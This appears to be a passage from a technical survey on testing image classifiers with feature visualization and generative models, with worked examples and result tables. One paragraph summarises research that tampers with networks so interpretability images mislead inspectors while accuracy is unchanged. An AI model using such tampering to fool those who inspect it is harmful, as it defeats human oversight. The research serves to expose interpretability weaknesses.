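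The same thing could happen with a generator whose training images rarely showed a dog's nose without the rest of the face. A search on a unit that responds only to noses would then return a dog's face, and a viewer might conclude that the unit detects dogs. *Feature Visualization* places priors on a scale from none to a search through real photographs. Images towards the photographic end are more realistic, but they make it harder to tell which features the network responds to and which merely accompany them.

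A tester can check a suspicious feature by removing it and running the network again. Darkening the second pixel in the example leaves the response at 1, so the response didn't depend on that pixel. In a photograph-like image, removing an object can create new edges or expose a different background, which may also affect the response.

Priors can also hide patterns that the network responds to. If a fault appears only with fine noise, a search that excludes fine noise will miss it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural evidence that matters to the model. Fel and colleagues similarly note that revealing spurious features may require images that depart from the natural frequency spectrum. This is a serious limitation for testers, who are often looking for inputs unlike ordinary photographs.

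### Whether better-looking images can be trusted

A useful image of what a unit responds to should help people predict the unit's behaviour. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Borowski and colleagues and by Zimmermann and colleagues as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of synthesized images.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a prediction task. Participants saw images synthesized for a class output, then two copies of one photograph, each with a square hiding a different part. They had to choose the copy that would activate the output more. A control group did the task without seeing any synthesized images.

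The 174 participants predicted better with MACO's images than with those made by *Feature Visualization*'s method. Images from the older method didn't significantly improve predictions compared with seeing no images, even though it already used random transformations and a Fourier search. Predictions were also significantly worse for the vision transformer than for two convolutional networks. The study is evidence that MACO is useful for class outputs, but it didn't include hidden units.

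#### How networks process synthesized images

An image can look right to people and still activate a unit in an unusual way. Geirhos and colleagues first showed that this is possible by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier. One component of the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthesized images. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of, for example, the "feather" unit, but for a synthesized image it passes on the response of a unit for donuts. Activation maximization then produces an image of a donut for a unit that responds to feathers whenever the input is an ordinary photograph.

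The researchers altered the whole last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical images without changing its accuracy. This method works because synthesized images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that selecting natural photographs for their high activation is also open to manipulation. They retrained a network so that different photographs produced the highest activations.

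Both manipulations require someone to tamper with the network, which Geirhos and colleagues consider unlikely in most cases, so they also examined ordinary networks. If an image synthesized for the "cat" output worked like a photograph of a cat, it should activate much the same units. The most overlap one could expect is that between two photographs of cats. They report that networks process synthesized images largely along different paths from natural ones.

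This finding weakens the case for using such images as tests, even when people can recognize them. A network might classify a synthesized image of a cat correctly through units that photographs of cats rarely activate, so passing the test would be poor evidence that the network can classify photographs correctly.

### From a recognizable image to a label

A person must recognize something in an image to label it, but that may not be enough to choose a class. Nguyen and colleagues often could not tell apart the images for similar classes. A viewer might recognize an antelope without knowing whether to write "hartebeest" or "impala". For Indian and African elephants, even the photographs that most activated the two outputs were almost impossible to distinguish.

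The expected label also has to come from somewhere other than the search. With a good prior, a search on the "cat" output of the network with swapped "cat" and "dog" outputs returns a picture of a dog. The mistake goes unnoticed when the expected label is the search's target, "cat", because the network also answers "cat". If someone who doesn't know the target labels the picture "dog", the network's answer fails and the tester finds the mistake.

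## Taking the expected label from an image generator

With some image generators, a tester can get an expected label without relying on the network under test or having a person label each image. A class-conditional generator takes a class as input and generates an image of that class. A text-to-image model takes a written prompt, such as "a photo of a pizza". If the tester requests a dog, "dog" becomes the expected label before the network processes the image.

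Let g(z, y) be the image that the generator draws for class y, where z is a list of random numbers that determines everything else, such as pose, colour and background. The tester fixes y and searches over z:

z* = argmax a(g(z, y)),

where a is the activation of the chosen unit. The test fails if the network assigns g(z*, y) to any class other than y. The unit can be a hidden neuron with no name, because the label comes from the request. The search can also look for errors directly, by lowering the network's confidence in y, and most testing programs of this kind do so.

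The requested class has to stay fixed during the search. DEXTER adjusts its prompt to suit the target unit, so the final prompt partly reflects the network and is not an independent label.

### The method of Dunn and colleagues

Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). GAN training uses two networks, a generator that draws images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a class label, so the generator learns to draw that class.

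Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a class y, such as "palace", and a wrong answer t, such as "castle".
2. Draw z at random and generate g(z, y). Keep the image only if the network classifies it as y.
3. Add an adjustment to the output of several layers inside the generator. Where layer i would output g_i(o), it now outputs g_i(o) + p_i. Every p_i starts at zero, so the first image is unchanged.
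4. Follow the gradient with respect to the adjustments p to reduce L(p) = max f_k(x) − f_t(x) + c, where x is the current image, the maximum runs over all classes k other than t, and c is a margin.
5. Stop when L(p) falls below zero. The network now prefers t by more than c, but the expected label is still y, so the test fails.

Suppose c is 0.2 and the network starts with 70% confidence in "palace" and 20% in "castle". Then L = 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the search brings the confidences to 30% and 60%, L becomes 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.1, and the search stops.

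The early layers of a generator tend to control whole features, such as an object's position, so Dunn and colleagues adjusted only the first six of 18 layers. A small adjustment to these layers can move a dog across a lawn, which changes many pixels but not the class. In a sample of 1,000 searches, every image changed much more than methods that alter pixels directly usually allow.

The total size of the adjustments must stay below a limit ε, because large adjustments could change the image's class. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people judged that about 80% of the altered images still showed the original class. Riccio and Tonella later found that this share varied widely between tasks.

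Dunn and colleagues tested whether the images reveal faults by planting faults in networks and judging the resulting images themselves. One network learned to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one. The researchers ran 100 searches from palaces towards "castle" and 100 in the other direction, and the sky visibly changed as expected in 67% and 73% of them, respectively. Another network learned to tell coffee mugs from cups by the side the handle was on, and only 15% and 16% of the images revealed that fault.

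Dunn and colleagues also produced at least 200 failing tests for each pair of classes on EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers at the time. Two adversarially trained networks classified only 27% and 24% of these images correctly, compared with 56% and 53% of images made by small pixel changes. They conclude that their method finds a different kind of fault. But some of the altered palaces may have come to look like castles, in which case "castle" was the right answer.

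### When the generator makes the mistake

Suppose a tester asks an image generator for dogs and reports 100 failures, which are images the network didn't label "dog". If people find that 30 of these images don't show a dog, at most 70 of the failures are the network's mistakes. The number may be lower, because some of the 70 images may show a dog beside another object that the network names instead.

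The other 30 images don't show that the network was right, either, because it may have classified a picture of a cat as a horse. Someone has to relabel these images before they can serve as tests. A test can also pass when the network is wrong, for example if the tester requests a dog, the generator produces a cat, and the network labels it "dog".

Even a reliable generator can cause most of the reported failures. In a second invented example, a tester generates 10,000 images at random, without a search, and 2% of them show the wrong class. The network misclassifies 1% of the images that show the requested class and correctly classifies all the others. It therefore makes 98 errors on the 9,800 images that show the requested class. The tester also records a failure for each of the other 200 images, because the network correctly names an object that differs from the one requested. Only 98 of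 the 298 reported failures, about a third, are network errors.

A search can make the problem worse, because it rewards any change that lowers the network's confidence in "dog", including one that removes the dog. A more accurate network has fewer real errors to find, and with a perfect network, every reported failure would come from an image that doesn't properly show the requested class.

### How often the requested class survives

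*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) measured this for three types of generator: class-conditional GANs, Stable Diffusion with a prompt naming the class, and a VAE, which has no class input and started from labelled images.

Each generator produced 100 starting images per task, and the researchers discarded those that the classifier got wrong. A genetic algorithm then changed the generator's input. In each round it kept the versions that brought the classifier closest to an error, combined them and added random changes. It stopped at the first misclassification or after 250 rounds.

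Two people judged each misclassified image, and an image counts as valid only if both judged it valid. The table gives the number that were valid and still showed the intended class, out of all misclassified images, for the larger of two step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
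| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

For the two generators that take a class or a prompt, only about a third of the reported failures (291 of 861) were valid images of the requested class. GANs did better on digits and diffusion models on photographs. According to the paper's text, diffusion models produced up to 32 times as many correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images as GANs, but the counts of 37 and 5 give a factor of about seven.

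Many of the other images were recognizable but showed something else. People found 82 of the diffusion model's 87 teddy-bear images valid, but only 46 of those still showed a teddy bear. The classifier may have been right about many of the remaining 36.

A smaller step didn't consistently help. With the diffusion model, it raised the share of correctly labelled house numbers from 4 of 95 to 15 of 66, but lowered the share for CIFAR-10 from 37 of 87 to 29 of 78. The guidance scale, which sets how closely Stable Diffusion follows the prompt, may also matter. Maryam and colleagues used 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 during the search for errors, so the prompt had less influence during the search.

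#### HyNeA

A more recent program, HyNeA, did better in a small study. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) adds a trainable copy of part of a diffusion model to the original, which stays unchanged. For ImageNet, HyNeA first generates an image of a requested class from random noise. It then adjusts the copy's weights until the network being tested predicts a chosen wrong class. A penalty on pixel changes keeps the result close to the first image.

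HyNeA produced 100 images for each of three ImageNet classifiers, and every image caused the intended error. The researchers showed people 20 HyNeA images from ten classes, in two batches of ten. They collected 11 usable responses for one batch and nine for the other. On average, people judged that 78.7% of the images still showed the requested class, and they were unsure about 2.5%.

The corresponding figures were 46.3% for the diffusion program from the 2024 benchmark and 28.7% for Mimicry, a program that uses a GAN. The 46.3% figure comes from only four images, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears. Agreement between the raters was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. HyNeA also used a newer generator than the other two programs, so the search method may not explain all the improvement.

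Weissl and colleagues also tested a network that detects facial attributes, such as glasses. They requested no attribute from the generator. HyNeA used the network's prediction for the first image as the reference and changed the image until that prediction reversed. If the network detects glasses at first but not later, the glasses may really have disappeared. No people judged these images, so the reversals alone don't show that the network made errors.

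#### Starting images that the network gets wrong

All three studies require the network to recognize a starting image before the search on a requested class begins. This rule makes it easier to see what the search changed, but it can discard real errors. In the 2024 benchmark, the classifier did not recognize 27 of the 100 starting images that the diffusion model generated for the class pizza. If some of those images clearly showed pizzas, the classifier had already failed those tests.

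The rule would also hide swapped "cat" and "dog" outputs, as in the earlier example. The network would label every clear picture of a dog "cat", so the program would discard these pictures and never begin the search. A tester can avoid this by having people check a sample of the discarded images.

### Starting from a labelled image instead

Sinvad also searches a learned space of images, but it starts from a labelled seed instead of requesting a class. It encodes the seed with a VAE, changes the resulting numbers, decodes them into a new image and gives that image the seed's label.

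Maryam and colleagues ran their VAEs the same way. The seed's label is more trustworthy than a generator's because it belongs to a real image, but the VAE may lose the object when it redraws the image. Their classifier recognized only 14 of 100 redrawn teddy bears and 25 of 100 redrawn pizzas. The VAE also has no class input that could keep the object the same during the search.

A class-conditional generator can produce any number of starting images, so the tester does not need a labelled image for each test. But the tester has to trust that each image shows the requested class, or have someone check.

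A generator doesn't by itself provide an expected label. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches a GAN for images on which two classifiers disagree, without requesting a particular class. The search scores each image by the distance between the classifiers' lists of confidences and adds 1 if their predictions differ. It also rewards images that differ from those already found. As with DeepXplore, disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong. The researchers expect some images to be invalid and filter them out after the search.

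### Keeping the search near typical images

One way to protect the label is to keep the generator's input close to its average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested a method called truncation on the GANs that Mimicry uses. The generator first turns its random input into a code w. Truncation replaces this code with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

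where w̄ is the average code and ψ lies between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes. If the average is 0 and one number in the code is 3, then ψ = 0.6 reduces that number to 1.8. Lower values of ψ usually give more realistic images with less variety.

For each starting image, the program mixed the image's code with the code of a rival class and looked for the smallest amount of mixing that changed the classifier's prediction. Two people then decided whether each result was a valid example of the original class, without knowing which ψ had produced it. They settled disagreements by discussion. The table gives the number they accepted out of 25 for each setting. The last column gives the average perceptual difference between the accepted MNIST images, so a higher value means more variety.

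| ψ | MNIST | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | Variety, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 | 23 | 13 | 0.194 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 24 | 13 | 0.224 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 25 | 16 | 0.215 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 25 | 15 | 0.190 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 24 | 17 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 25 | 16 | 0.143 |

On MNIST, the share of accepted images rose from 44% without truncation to 80% at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 68% at ψ = 0.5. With only 25 images per setting, the drop from 20 accepted images to 17 could easily be chance. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller, and the clothing images left little room for improvement.

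Truncation can also reveal a classifier error that the original image did not. Merabishvili and colleagues show a digit that people didn't accept as its class at ψ = 1, although the test passed because the classifier gave the requested answer. At ψ = 0.55 people accepted the image, but the classifier's answer was now wrong and the test failed.

The drawback of truncation is that it makes unusual images rarer. Suppose one number in the code controls how far a digit leans and follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier fails only on digits that lean by more than 2 in either direction. Without truncation, about 4.6% of random images lean that far. At ψ = 0.6, the original number has to exceed 3.33 in size, which happens in about 0.09% of images. The leaning digits may be legible, but the tester sees them about fifty times less often.

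### Images outside the generator's range

A generator may also be unable to produce the image that would reveal a fault, even without truncation. Dunn and colleagues trained a network to tell oranges from lemons by whether leaves were present. When they searched from oranges towards "lemon", 69% of the tests revealed the fault, typically by removing leaves. Only 11% did when they searched from lemons towards "orange". They suspect BigGAN rarely produces lemons surrounded by leaves. A tester who started only from lemons might have missed the fault.

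The same limitation applies to hidden units. In the two-pixel example, suppose the generator can draw the class pattern (1, 0.8) only at full strength or weaker, so its images are s(1, 0.8) with s between 0 and 1. A unit with weights (1, −1) responds to these images with 0.2s, which is at most 0.2. If the tester counts the unit as active above 0.5, no search over the generator's input will activate it. A search over all images of length 1, without the generator, finds (0.71, −0.71), which gives a response of 1.41 but has no expected label.

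Dunn and colleagues adjust the generator's internal activations, which can extend the range of images it produces. But large adjustments make the image less likely to show the requested class, so the tester again has to check what the image shows.

A failed search doesn't prove that the unit stays inactive on all real images. GANs can leave out parts of their training data, and the search may have stopped at a low peak. The tester can run labelled photographs through the network to see whether any activate the unit. If one does, that photograph can serve as the test.
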